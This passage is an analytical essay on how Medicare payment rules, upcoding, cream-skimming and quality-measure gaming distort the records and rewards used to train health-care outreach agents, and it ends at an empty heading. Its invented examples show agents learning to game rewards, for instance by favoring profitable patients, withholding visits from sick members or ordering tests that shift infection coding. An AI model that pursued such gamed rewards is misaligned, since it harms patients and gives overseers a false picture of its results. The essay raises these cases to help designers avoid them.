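Many of the extra diagnoses come without any treatment. Plans add codes through health risk assessments, which are questionnaires or checkups that a nurse may do at home, and through chart reviews like the one in Mr. Smith's case. For 2022, MedPAC counted 5.7 million condition categories that appeared only on a health risk assessment, with no other visit or hospital stay for the condition that year. Another 9.0 million came only from chart reviews. Together, these two groups brought plans about $34 billion in 2023 and made up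 about half of all coding intensity.

A diagnosis with no treatment is hard for an outreach agent to interpret. The member may have the disease and need a nurse's visit because nobody is treating it, or may not have the disease at all, which would make the visit a waste.

### The dispute over the size of the gap

MedPAC expects Medicare to spend 14 percent more, or $76 billion, on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this, which corresponds to risk scores about 4 percent too high after CMS's standard reduction of 5.9 percent. A larger part, $57 billion, comes from favorable selection, meaning that members would have cost less than their risk scores predict even before the plan did anything. Without either effect, MedPAC thinks the plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

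Early in 2026, CMS officials Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp published a smaller estimate in *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*, putting the excess that remains after the standard reduction at 1.5 to 2.0 percent. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the industry, responded quickly with a memo, *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*. In it, Buck (2026) compared the new estimate with MedPAC's earlier one of 10 percent and said MedPAC's methodology had "major flaws".

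Both estimates use the same method, which assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill, on average, in both programs. For 2024, MedPAC starts with people whose risk scores depend on diagnoses. Their average score was 1.186 in Medicare Advantage and 1.028 in traditional Medicare. Scores based on demographics alone average 1.004 and 1.005, so demographics explain none of the difference, and the method attributes all of it, 15.4 percent, to coding. Including new members, whose scores don't yet depend on diagnoses, lowers the estimate to 14.7 percent, and applying the standard reduction lowers it to 7.9 percent.

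The estimates use different years and formulas. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new version of its risk formula, to replace V24. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) reports that V28 drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to exploit. The CMS officials took diagnoses from 2022, when V24 was still in force, and estimated what the excess would have been under V28. Plans in 2022 had no reason to code for a formula that didn't exist yet. Adler and colleagues expect the real effect of V28 to be smaller, because insurers and doctors can adjust to it.

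MedPAC's 10 percent was the excess in 2022 under V24. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that the CMS officials' analysis also gives 10 percent for that case. MedPAC's 4 percent is for 2026 under V28, after four more years of growth in coding, which MedPAC measured at 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Adding 0.7 points a year for four years to the officials' 1.5 to 2.0 percent gives 4.3 to 4.8 percent, slightly more than MedPAC's figure. KFF and the Schaeffer Center both consider the estimates consistent. One author of the Schaeffer Center's article used to be MedPAC's vice chair, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

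So the officials' number is encouraging about V28 but isn't evidence against MedPAC's estimate. A better objection is that both estimates treat any difference in scores that demographics can't explain as coding, even if members of private plans really are sicker. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges this on a conference poster. A study by the data company Inovalon, supported by the insurers' trade group AHIP, found that members are sicker, but it covered only 10,287 of some 35 million members, all of whom had joined a plan at about 65. Other research, including work by Inovalon's own researchers, found instead that people entering private plans had risk scores 10 percent lower just before they joined. If that holds generally, MedPAC's estimate is too low.

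Adding race and the original reason for Medicare eligibility to the demographic data barely changes MedPAC's result. Researchers who used other methods, such as following people who switch programs, mostly find somewhat larger gaps. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* also concludes that CMS's reduction is probably too small. Given this evidence, about 4 percent seems a fair estimate of the excess remaining in 2026, though V28 is new and plans have only begun to respond to it.

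The variation in coding across organizations matters more to an agent's designer than the average. Among the ten largest Medicare Advantage organizations in 2024, coding ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above. The change in formula from V24 to V28 also affected organizations differently. Three organizations that MedPAC mentions all coded between 14.5 and 14.9 percent above traditional Medicare under V24, but 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent above it under V28. A designer who multiplied every risk score by one correction factor would overcorrect some plans and undercorrect others.

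### One code in four rewards

These studies test how payment rules affect recorded data, but none of them trained an agent. The discussion of rewards that follows is therefore inference, and its figures are invented except for the CMS weights.

A nurse visits the 74-year-old man from the earlier example and records his heart failure, which nobody had coded that year. If the visit changes nothing else, the new code's effect on the reward depends on where the designer has used diagnosis codes.

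| Use of codes | Example of a reward | Effect of the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −1 for each newly recorded case of heart failure | −1 |
| Severity adjustment | Expected minus actual hospital admissions, where heart failure adds 0.10 to the expected number | +0.10 |
| Risk score to be lowered | Old risk score minus new risk score | −0.589 |
| State only | −1 for each emergency visit | None at first, but the man now looks sicker to the agent |

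Although the code is correct in every case, the agent learns to avoid the visit under the first and third rewards and to seek it out under the second.

### Codes as the outcome

An illness counts against the agent only if it happens and a doctor or nurse codes it, so the expected penalty is the chance of the illness times the chance that they code it.

Suppose that 10 percent of members whom nobody contacts develop a complication, and that home visits reduce the rate to 8 percent. Suppose also that half of complications are recorded without a visit and 80 percent with one. The recorded rates are 5 percent without a visit and 6.4 percent with one, so the agent learns that home visits cause complications. This happens whenever visits raise the rate of recording by a larger factor than they lower the rate of illness. Here the recording rate rises by a factor of 1.6, and a factor of 1.25 would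 have been enough to hide the benefit in the records.

Some of this would occur under any payment rule, because people who see a nurse have more chances to receive a diagnosis. Payment based on diagnoses makes it worse by giving the plan a reason to have the nurse look for codes. False codes add to the problem. If every visit is another chance to record an old stroke as a new one, as may have happened in Louisiana, an agent that loses a point for each recorded stroke will keep nurses away from people who have had one.

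The effect reverses if the designer treats a new diagnosis as a success. For example, a screening program might give the agent a point for each case of diabetes it uncovers. Upcoding would then draw the agent toward members and clinics where diagnoses are easiest to add, whether or not anyone treats the disease afterwards. Payment rules can also make a code rarer, as when a hospital loses money by reporting an infection. An agent penalized for recorded infections would then favor hospitals that hide them.

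### Codes as the severity adjustment

Upcoding can still affect a reward that counts deaths, even though deaths are much harder to miscode than heart failure. Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths, so a fair comparison needs an expected number of deaths, which usually comes from diagnosis codes.

An agent might recommend one of two hospitals for similar patients. Within a month, 10 of every 100 patients die at Hospital A and 9 of every 100 die at Hospital B. Hospital A codes more aggressively, so its diagnosis codes imply 12 expected deaths, while Hospital B's imply 10. If the reward is expected minus actual deaths, Hospital A scores 2 and Hospital B scores 1. The agent therefore recommends Hospital A, where one more patient in every 100 dies.

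Upcoding thus pulls the agent toward whatever action or provider produces more codes, the opposite of its effect on most outcome rewards. Coding differs enough between hospitals to matter. Crespin and colleagues estimated that the additional coding since 2011 had moved 3.6 percent of discharges to the top severity level in New York by 2019, and 14.5 percent in Washington State. An agent that compared hospitals in the two states on adjusted results would overrate Washington's.

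A designer can prevent part of this by computing the expected number only from diagnoses that were in the record before the agent made its choice. Both hospitals then start from the same figure for the same patient, so an error in it can't change their ranking. This works less well for an agent that decides every week, because a code the nurse adds this week counts toward next week's expected number. The designer could set the expected number once, on the day a member enters the program, but after a few months it would be out of date for anyone whose health had really changed.

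### A risk score to be lowered

As the previous section showed, an agent rewarded when risk scores fall has reason to steer members away from doctors. CMS's exclusion of diagnoses from audio-only calls strengthens that incentive. If the designer uses CMS's score, a phone call can help a member without any risk of raising the score, while a home visit can produce a diagnosis that raises it. The agent will therefore favor calls, even for members who need a physical exam.

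Upcoding also inflates the score the agent starts from. Suppose a plan adds a diagnosis worth 0.3 points through a home assessment, and no one records it again the following year. The score falls by 0.3, and the agent attributes the drop to whatever it did in the meantime. If it sent text messages, it learns to treat them as effective. The same thing happens with real conditions that are rarely recorded. Members with many one-time codes become the agent's easiest successes, and if the team counts only the people it contacts, these members will crowd out those with fewer codes and more lasting illness.

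Changes in the formula have a similar effect on a larger scale. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* reports that scores are 5.8 percent lower under V28 than under V24, with wide differences between insurers. The new formula made nobody healthier, but in training data from before and after the change, an agent would register improvement in many members, especially those whose diagnoses CMS removed from the formula.

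### Codes as the state the agent sees

Finally, suppose the designer keeps diagnosis codes out of the reward and penalizes only emergency visits, which we can assume the claims record correctly. The agent still has to distinguish members from one another, and it does so largely by their diagnoses.

Suppose a home visit prevents 0.10 emergencies on average for a person with heart failure and 0.01 for a person without it. If 90 percent of the members with a heart failure code have the disease, the agent learns that visiting a member with the code prevents 0.091 emergencies. If the plan codes so freely that only 60 percent have it, the figure drops to 0.064. If visits to members with lung disease prevent 0.07, the agent will then send the nurses to them instead, and members with heart failure will lose their visits because the plan gave the same code to so many people without the disease.

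Accurate codes can also lower the average benefit of a visit for patients with a given code. When a plan looks harder for heart failure, it finds patients with milder disease, who may gain less from a visit. But fuller recording also has an advantage, since the agent can't send a nurse for a disease that is missing from its data. It helps most when all organizations record to the same standard, but payment rules give them different reasons to record.

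The direction reverses when an agent is trained in one place and used in another. An agent trained where codes are sparse learns to treat a heart failure code as a sign of serious disease. In a plan that codes heavily, it will then send nurses to too many members who don't need them, and members whose doctors record little will wait longer.

The same can happen even if no one moves the agent. An agent that learned from earlier records to send nurses to members with high scores would gradually shift those visits toward the patients of doctors who join corporate practices, like those Meyers and colleagues followed. Equally sick people whose doctors stayed independent would get fewer visits.

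## Cream-skimming and rewards learned from selected patients

Payment affects which patients appear in the data as well as what their records contain. Cream-skimming means attracting or keeping patients who cost less than the payment they bring, and avoiding the others. Even with risk adjustment, a plan can profit from choosing its members if it can predict their costs better than the risk score does.

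A plan or clinic can cream-skim without turning anyone away. For example, a plan might offer free gym memberships and make it slow and tiresome to see a specialist. Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, modeled two providers competing for patients. *Creaming* is giving low-cost patients more services than they need, *skimping* is giving high-cost patients too few, and *dumping* is avoiding high-cost patients. In the model, a provider reimbursed for its costs gives all patients more services than they need. A provider paid a price fixed in advance creams the healthier patients and skimps on the sicker ones, and any provider that dumps also skimps.

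### What the risk score leaves out

Two people with the same risk score can have very different costs. The USC Schaeffer Center reports that average spending in traditional Medicare, after risk adjustment, is about three and a half times the median, and that 70 percent of people spend less than the average. A plan that receives the average therefore profits from most people with a given score and loses heavily on a few.

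Medicare refined its risk adjustment in 2004, which let economists study how selection responded. Before then, payments depended mainly on age, sex and similar facts, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in costs. The new formula added about 70 disease groups and explained 11 percent. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, cite estimates that insurers can predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the variation.

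They explain the problem with three imaginary people. Their figures have no units, but we can read them as thousands of dollars.

| Person | Cost | Payment before | Payment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 |

Before the change, the most profitable member is the healthy one, who brings in $3,000 more than he costs. Afterwards it is the patient in remission, who brings in $3,500 more than he costs, so the government overpays by more under the better formula. The overpayment doesn't always grow. If the two cancer patients cost $7,000 and $12,000, it would be only $2,500. The result depends on how widely costs vary among people with the same score, and they vary most among the sick.

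Brown and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of Medicare members from 1994 to 2006, with just over 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. Before 2004, the people who moved had risk scores 0.305 points lower than those who stayed. The new formula closed about a third of that gap. But the costs of the people who moved fell by more than $1,200 a year relative to their scores. The two changes roughly canceled out, and private plans went on attracting people who cost much less than average.

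The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, and men did not. Brown and colleagues couldn't establish how plans attracted these women, but they suspect targeted advertising.

Brown and colleagues are more cautious about the total cost. Their 2011 working paper concluded that overpayments had risen, while the published summary says only that there is no evidence of a net reduction. Evidence on 2007 and 2008 is mixed, perhaps because Medicare had by then raised its payments for everyone in private plans, which gave the plans less reason to select among patients.

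### A hospital that attracted the wrong patients

Plans can also select members through the hospitals they cover. *Adverse selection and network design under regulated plan prices* (Kreider, Layton and colleagues, 2024) studied a nonprofit Medicaid plan in New York City that added a renowned cancer hospital to its network at the start of 2005. No other private Medicaid plan in the city covered the hospital. The plan's share of Medicaid members with cancer rose from 3.6 to 5.4 percent, while its share of other members hardly changed.

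Each new cancer patient cost the plan about $800 a month and brought in $203. Although there were only about 276 of them, the researchers estimate that they lost the plan $172,000 a month at the peak and cut its profit margin by 15 percent. The plan dropped the hospital after one year, the extra cancer patients left, and no Medicaid plan covered the hospital for the next eight years.

Most of these patients would have used the hospital anyway. Kreider and colleagues estimate that the plan's decision to cover the hospital raised total Medicaid use of it by at most 22 percent. Dropping the hospital therefore mainly moved costs to whoever covered the patients next, but a reward computed from the plan's own spending would count the full reduction in that spending as a saving.

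Risk adjustment was weak in New York's Medicaid program at the time. In the researchers' simulations, improving the formula would have made the hospital worth covering only if the formula were nearly perfect and the plan had generous margins. A bonus of $5 to $10 per member per month for covering the hospital would have been enough.

### Who does the selecting?

MedPAC estimates that favorable selection will add about 11 percent to Medicare Advantage payments in 2026. It counts selection that results from patients' own choices as well as from plans' conduct. Some people rarely see a doctor for reasons unrelated to their health and may not mind a plan's limits on their choice of doctors. Others are healthier than their risk scores indicate. MedPAC says these causes often cannot be separated, so the 11 percent is not a measure of cream-skimming. A person who dislikes doctors would cost less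 than predicted under any payment rule, and only selection that would change with the rule contributes to payment-driven error.

To make the estimate, MedPAC compares what people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan spent before the move with what their scores predicted. It then estimates how the gap changes as members age in the plan, leave or die, and extends the result to members who never used traditional Medicare. It estimates that members in 2023 would have cost traditional Medicare 9 percent less than predicted. The effect on payments stayed between 9 and 11 percent every year from 2015 to 2023, even as a larger share of people joined private plans.

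Brian Miller, a MedPAC commissioner and professor at Johns Hopkins, told Healthcare Dive that people who switch are a "narrow and biased sample", although he agrees that Medicare overpays some plans. MedPAC points to two recent studies of people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible for Medicare. Both found even stronger selection than MedPAC had found among switchers. The studies covered only people who already had commercial insurance or Medicaid, so the exact size of the effect is still debatable, but Miller's objection is little reason to think it is small.

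### Two patients and two rewards

An invented example shows how selection can get into a reward. A plan receives $1,000 a month for each of two members, and a nurse has time to call only one of them this month.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost without a call | $800 | $1,300 |
| Cost with a call | $750 | $1,100 |
| Saving from the call | $50 | $200 |
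| Margin with a call | $250 | −$100 |

An agent rewarded for the saving calls the second patient, while an agent rewarded for the margin on the patient it calls chooses the first. The margin includes the $200 that the plan was already earning on the first patient and the $300 that it was already losing on the second, neither of which resulted from the call.

The designer could instead add up the margin on both patients, whichever one the nurse calls. The total would be −$50 after a call to the first patient and $100 after a call to the second, so the agent would correctly choose the second. The payments then act as the constant discussed earlier, which is harmless only while the membership stays the same. If a program counts only the patients it enrolls, the payments it counts depend on whom it enrolls, so they are not constant even when the membership stays the same.

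Perfect risk adjustment would also solve the problem. If the plan received $800 for the first patient and $1,300 for the second, the margin on the patient called would equal the saving. The error therefore comes from the payment formula, but Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a better but still imperfect formula may only move it to other patients.

### How selection gets into the training data

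The selection studies didn't train any agents, so the rest of this argument is inference and again uses invented figures. The simplest problem is that the patients plans avoided are missing from the logs. An agent trained on the New York plan's 2007 claims would have had few examples of people with advanced cancer, and so little basis for estimating how outreach might affect them.

Selection can also distort what the agent learns about common diseases, much as heavy coding can. Suppose half of all people with heart failure have a mild form, for which a nurse's home visit prevents an average of 0.02 emergencies, and half have a severe form, for which it prevents 0.20. The average across both groups is 0.11. If a plan has attracted patients so that 80 percent of its members with heart failure have the mild form, the average in its logs will be 0.056. That figure is correct for the plan's own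 members, but if an insurer with a normal mix of patients bought the agent, it would send too few nurses to its members with heart failure.

Skimping is harder to notice because the patients stay in the data. If a plan rarely sends nurses to its sickest members, an agent can't learn from the plan's logs whether a visit would help them. The sepsis records have the same kind of gap. With creaming, nurses mostly visit people who would have done well anyway, so the visits look effective unless the agent has good information on how healthy those people were beforehand.

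Members who leave a plan can look like successes because the plan has no record of their later emergencies. Brown and colleagues found that the sickest members of private plans were the most likely to return to traditional Medicare. Suppose a plan has 100 very sick members. If nurses visit them, all 100 stay and 25 have an emergency in the next three months. If the plan only sends text messages, 20 leave. Ten of those 20 have an emergency, as do 20 of the 80 who stay. That makes 30 emergencies with text messages, but the plan records only the 20 among members who stayed, so the agent learns that texts work better than visits.

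Dividing instead by the number of members who remain gives 25 percent for both actions, which still hides the benefit of the visits. The designer needs to know what happened to the people who left, or at least to treat their outcomes as unknown.

Some members leave because their plan closes. In plans not run through an employer, this happened to about 1 percent of members a year from 2018 through 2024 and to 10 percent in 2026, according to Open Minds' *Medicare Advantage Forced Disenrollment Rate Increased From 1% To 10% By 2026*, which summarizes a study in JAMA. Outreach didn't cause those departures, but a designer can't treat them as random, because insurers have been pulling out of markets that perform poorly for them.

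Finally, an agent that controls outreach can select patients itself. Suppose its reward is the margin on the whole membership. A call saves $50 once for the first patient or $200 once for the second, and makes the patient called 10 percentage points more likely to stay for the next year. The plan earns $2,400 a year on the first patient and loses $3,600 a year on the second, so calling the first gains $50 + $240 = $290, while calling the second gains $200 − $360 = −$160. The agent therefore calls the first patient, and would call nobody rather than call the second. Any retention effect above 2.5 percentage points is enough to make it favor the first patient over the second.

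An agent can cream-skim without being programmed to avoid sick people. If its data include members' sex and disease categories, it could learn that women in the cancer category are more profitable than men in that category, and call the women more often.

### Ranking patients by benefit instead of risk

Most care programs rank patients by risk, meaning the predicted chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay, rather than by margin. This directs resources toward sick people, but not always toward those the program can help. A patient who is unconscious on a ventilator is at very high risk, and a call from a community health worker won't change that. Someone who has just started insulin may be at lower risk but gain much more from a call.

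Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared a ranking by risk with a ranking by predicted benefit among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State who were in the top 30 percent for risk. From May through August 2024, every clinic used the risk ranking. In September, clinics with 4,694 of the patients switched to the benefit ranking. It used a model to predict each patient's emergency visits and hospital stays with and without outreach, and put the patients with the largest difference first. Outreach staff received a new list each month and didn't know which method had produced it.

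The top thirds of the benefit and risk rankings overlapped by only 20.4 percent. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favored patients with newer diagnoses and fewer diseases, as well as those who had trouble getting or taking their medicines or had recently lost a reliable source of food. The risk ranking favored patients with several chronic diseases and many past hospital visits.

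After the switch, patients at the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected under the risk ranking, a drop of about half.

The study was not randomized. The clinics and Waymark, the company that ran the outreach, decided together which clinics would switch, based partly on which were ready and had enough past data. The researchers matched similar patients and compared changes over time to account for lasting differences between the clinics. They also found no similar change among lower-risk patients who weren't eligible for outreach. But if something else changed that autumn for high-risk patients at the clinics that switched, the estimate would include its effect too. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result if it had as little as a 1.5-fold association with both the choice of clinics and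 the number of visits. The comparison also covered only four months in one health system.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. About 31 percent of the patients completed at least one meeting or call with the outreach team, and their visits fell by 208.4 per 1,000 member-months. Averaged over all patients, that accounts for about 64 of the overall drop of 92.4. The remaining 28 would have to come from patients who never completed one, whose visits would have had to fall by roughly a third. Sheth and colleagues attribute the large overall effect to the high risk of everyone in the study, but that applies to both figures, so it doesn't explain the gap. Sampling error could explain most of it, and so could another change at the clinics. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, which is paid out of the savings from fewer acute visits. Ranking patients by benefit is sound, but I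 would not rely on the estimate until someone repeats the study with random assignment.

Moving the sickest patients down a list may look like cream-skimming. One way to check is to imagine that the payer changes what it pays for a patient, while the patient's health and the effect of outreach stay the same. If the patient's place on the list changes, the ranking depends on payment. In the two-patient example, the margin reward fails this test and the savings reward passes. Sheth and colleagues' ranking also passes, because it used predicted visits rather than money. It also couldn't favor healthy people by much, because everyone on the list was at high risk.

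The choice of outcome is more doubtful. Acute visits are a reasonable measure of health, and earlier trials had used them, but they are also what Waymark's contracts pay it to reduce. A patient with advanced cancer might benefit greatly from help with pain or with getting to appointments and still make just as many acute visits. That patient would rank low, but might rank much higher if the contract paid for comfort.

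A low predicted benefit can also come from poor data. The model learned by comparing patients who had engaged with the outreach team to those who had not. It could adjust for recorded differences, such as age and past visits, but not for unrecorded ones, such as motivation. If people without stable housing seldom answered the phone, the data held little evidence about how much a visit would help them.

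A low predicted benefit is a good reason for a nurse to call another member first. But if the plan also used that prediction to decide whose specialists to drop from the network, or which members to let leave without contacting them, it would be skimping and dumping in Ellis's sense, even if the predictions were accurate.

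## Quality-measure gaming and rewards copied from contracts

A designer who can't measure health directly may reward the agent for results that payers already treat as signs of good care, such as fewer infections, fewer return trips to the hospital or lower blood pressure. Payers have tied money to measures like these for years, and researchers have studied how hospitals and clinics responded. Some improved their care, others improved their numbers without improving care, and many probably did some of each.

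### Infections recorded as present on admission

On any given day, about 1 in 25 American hospital patients has an infection caused by treatment there. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals to treat several common kinds, including infections from urinary catheters and from tubes placed in large veins. It still pays if the patient arrived with the infection, which usually means the hospital detected it within 48 hours of admission. The hospital itself reports whether the infection was present on arrival.

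Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for misreporting by comparing states. Some states had strict rules that required hospitals to report details of each infection and held them accountable for the accuracy of those reports. Hospitals in those states followed infection-prevention practices more closely and seemed to detect infections sooner. If all hospitals had reported honestly, those hospitals should have reported fewer infections acquired in the hospital and more present on admission than hospitals in other states.

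Medicare claims showed the opposite. After adjustment for patients' age, medical history and similar factors, hospitals in strict states reported about 1.2 fewer infections present on admission per 1,000 stays than hospitals in other states, and about 0.5 more acquired in the hospital. The most likely explanation is that hospitals in other states were reporting some hospital-acquired infections as present on admission, or not reporting them at all.

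Hospitals in the less strict states reported 58,520 infections a year as present on admission. Bastani and colleagues estimate that 10,817 of these, or 18.5 percent, were actually acquired in the hospital. The estimate assumes that the adjustment captured all the relevant differences between patients and that hospitals in strict states never misreport. If those hospitals do misreport, the estimate is too low. The cost to Medicare, about $200 million, is much less certain. Bloodstream infections account for $173 million of it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $2.2 million to $989 million.

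Direct reviews of medical records have produced conflicting results. One review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that both kinds of misreporting were common, while federal inspectors who checked a few hundred records nationwide found very little. Bastani and colleagues take no position on whether the misreporting is deliberate. A coder who misreads a nurse's note can produce the same claim as one who wants to avoid a penalty.

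An agent trained on these claims could learn to do the same. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients with urinary catheters develop an infection in the hospital. The agent can either remind staff to remove catheters early, which prevents 3 of the infections, or order a urine test for every patient on arrival. The tests prevent no infections, but they detect harmless bacteria, which leads the hospital to record 5 of the 10 later infections as present on admission. The hospital would then record 7 hospital-acquired infections with the reminders and 5 with the tests, so an agent penalized for recorded infections would order the tests.

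### Did the readmission penalties work?

Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has penalized hospitals when too many Medicare patients return within 30 days. Readmissions fell for the conditions it covers, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline was real and how much of it the program caused.

Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it expects based on the patients' recorded diagnoses. In January 2011, CMS raised the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 24, according to *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*. Longer lists raised the expected number of readmissions, so hospitals could look better without improving their care.

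For this reason, *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* calls the reported improvement "illusory or overstated". *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports that allowing for the longer lists removes 48 percent of the decline in adjusted readmission rates. After a further correction for hospitals' different starting rates, the decline was statistically indistinguishable from the declines in comparison groups.

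Payment incentives caused only part of this error. The longer claim format would presumably have been introduced without the penalties, but the penalties gave hospitals another reason to fill in the extra lines.

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalties with those that had less, and found real gains. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths from heart attacks also fell. Better care accounts for about half of the improvement. An earlier version of the paper also examined changes in which patients hospitals chose to admit, a less welcome mechanism.

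Other results are less favorable. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, which presumably had more at stake, did not reduce readmissions more than other hospitals did. *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, by Gupta, David and Kim, found that a large home health care company gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the extra care does not appear to have reduced readmissions.

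The penalties may also have harmed patients. Wadhera and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2018 that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among heart attack patients. They found no significant association between the program and deaths within 45 days of admission, and left open whether the program had caused the rise.

The penalties probably improved some care, but by less than the official numbers suggested. The evidence on deaths deserves the most weight because hospitals can't change death rates by listing more diagnoses, unless researchers adjust the rates for those diagnoses. That evidence conflicts across diseases.

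### Ratings and waiting times

A measure can also improve when only the accounting changes. Until Congress changed the rules in 2018, an insurer could merge a low-rated Medicare Advantage contract into a high-rated one. The insurer then received the higher rating's bonus for members of the low-rated contract, although their care had not changed. An agent rewarded according to its plan's star rating would have received a much larger reward on the day of the merger.

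Waiting times are easy to falsify when the people judged on them also keep the records. *Financial Rewards for Health Care Program Outcomes* (Weisbrod, 2025) describes how appointment schedulers and supervisors at US veterans' hospitals understated how long patients waited to see a doctor.

England offers a better test because researchers have studied both the gaming and its effect on patients. In the early 2000s, the government told hospitals to treat and then admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours. The results affected managers' jobs and hospitals' reputations more than hospitals' finances. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how hospitals and ambulance services gamed such targets. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some ambulance services recorded a suspiciously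 large number of responses just under their eight-minute target.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, later estimated the four-hour target's effect on patients. They used the bunching of waits just below four hours to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14 percent. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, which raised costs, but the evidence suggests that the shorter waits caused the fall in deaths.

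A measure can therefore be gamed and still help. Hospitals could meet the target by manipulating the clock or by treating people sooner, and they evidently treated enough people sooner to make a difference. A designer who finds gaming still needs to check an outcome that gaming can't affect, such as deaths, to judge whether the measure does more harm than good.

The English result may not apply to software. Weisbrod recommends weak financial rewards because strong ones tend to raise measured performance without raising real performance. Medicare's hospital programs use weak rewards. Their bonuses and penalties are at most 1 to 3 percent of the base payment, according to Bastani, Bayati and colleagues in *Analysis of Medicare Pay-for-Performance Contracts*. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, weak rewards rely on people's other reasons to do good work, which a software agent lacks. Multiplying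 all the agent's rewards by 0.01 doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the agent will game a small reward as thoroughly as a large one.

### A reward built from a Medicare contract

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, took a reward for software agents directly from a payment contract. Their agent would help manage chronic diseases such as high blood pressure and diabetes. It could recommend clinical actions, such as a stronger medicine, and carry out operational ones, such as scheduling a visit or a lab test. After each new measurement, it would receive

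R = w_G · G + w_O · O + w_C · C − ρ(a)

G is 1 the first time a reading shows a minimum improvement, and 0 otherwise. O is 1 the first time the patient reaches an intermediate milestone, such as a larger improvement or the full dose of a medicine, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 once the disease has stayed under control for a confirmation period. The weights set the size of each bonus, with w_G ≤ w_O ≤ w_C. The last term, ρ(a), is the burden the action places on patients and staff. Later rewards count for less, so the agent gets more reward by reaching each milestone sooner.

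Three bonuses give the agent more to learn from than one. Singh and colleagues estimate that a typical patient would generate 0.7 to 1.5 bonuses a year under this reward, compared with about 0.2 if only control earned a bonus. A reward based on deaths would produce about one event per 100 patient-years.

The contract is ACCESS, a ten-year voluntary program that CMS launched in traditional Medicare on July 5, 2026. CMS pays an organization a fixed amount for each patient it manages, up to $420 in the first year for someone with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or clogged arteries. CMS holds back half of that amount until the 12 months end, then pays according to results. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets two targets for most measures, and a patient who reaches either one meets the measure.

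| Measure | Minimum improvement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the higher number) | Fall of 15 mmHg | Below 130 mmHg |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, for people with diabetes | Fall of 1 percentage point | Below 7.5% |
| LDL cholesterol, for people with abnormal blood fats | Fall of 30 mg/dL | Below 100 mg/dL, or below 70 with clogged arteries |
| Weight | Loss of 5% | Body mass index below 30, with a gain of no more than 5% |

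CMS states that the minimum improvement is not the final clinical goal. A patient who starts at 160 mmHg meets the measure at 145, but the goal is still to get below 130.

An organization receives full payment if at least 50 percent of its patients meet every measure required for them. Below that, the payment shrinks in proportion but never falls below half of the full amount. For example, an organization with 40 percent receives 80 percent of the full amount.

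Singh and colleagues describe the rule as requiring half of patients to reach either target, which leaves out the word "every". With that word included, if patients had four measures to meet and met each one 80 percent of the time, independently, only 41 percent would meet all four, and the organization would lose 18 percent of its payment.

ACCESS has no weights like w_G and w_C. Singh and colleagues write that the weights are "not analyst-chosen" and argue that these two should be roughly equal because CMS accepts either improvement or control. But under ACCESS, a patient who reaches both targets earns the organization no more than a patient who reaches one, while the agent collects a bonus for each. ACCESS also has no intermediate tier and pays nothing extra for speed. Singh and colleagues define diabetes control as an HbA1c below 7.0 percent, which also differs from the ACCESS definition.

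Some of these differences favor patients. In a group of 100, each success from the 26th to the 50th adds 2 percent to the organization's payment, and the 51st adds nothing. An agent trained on that payment would earn no more reward for helping patients once 50 had met their targets. The reward from Singh and colleagues counts every patient, and it gives credit for better blood pressure even if the same patient's cholesterol stays high. But a reward that differs from the contract in these ways can't be justified by citing the contract.

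### What the simulation found

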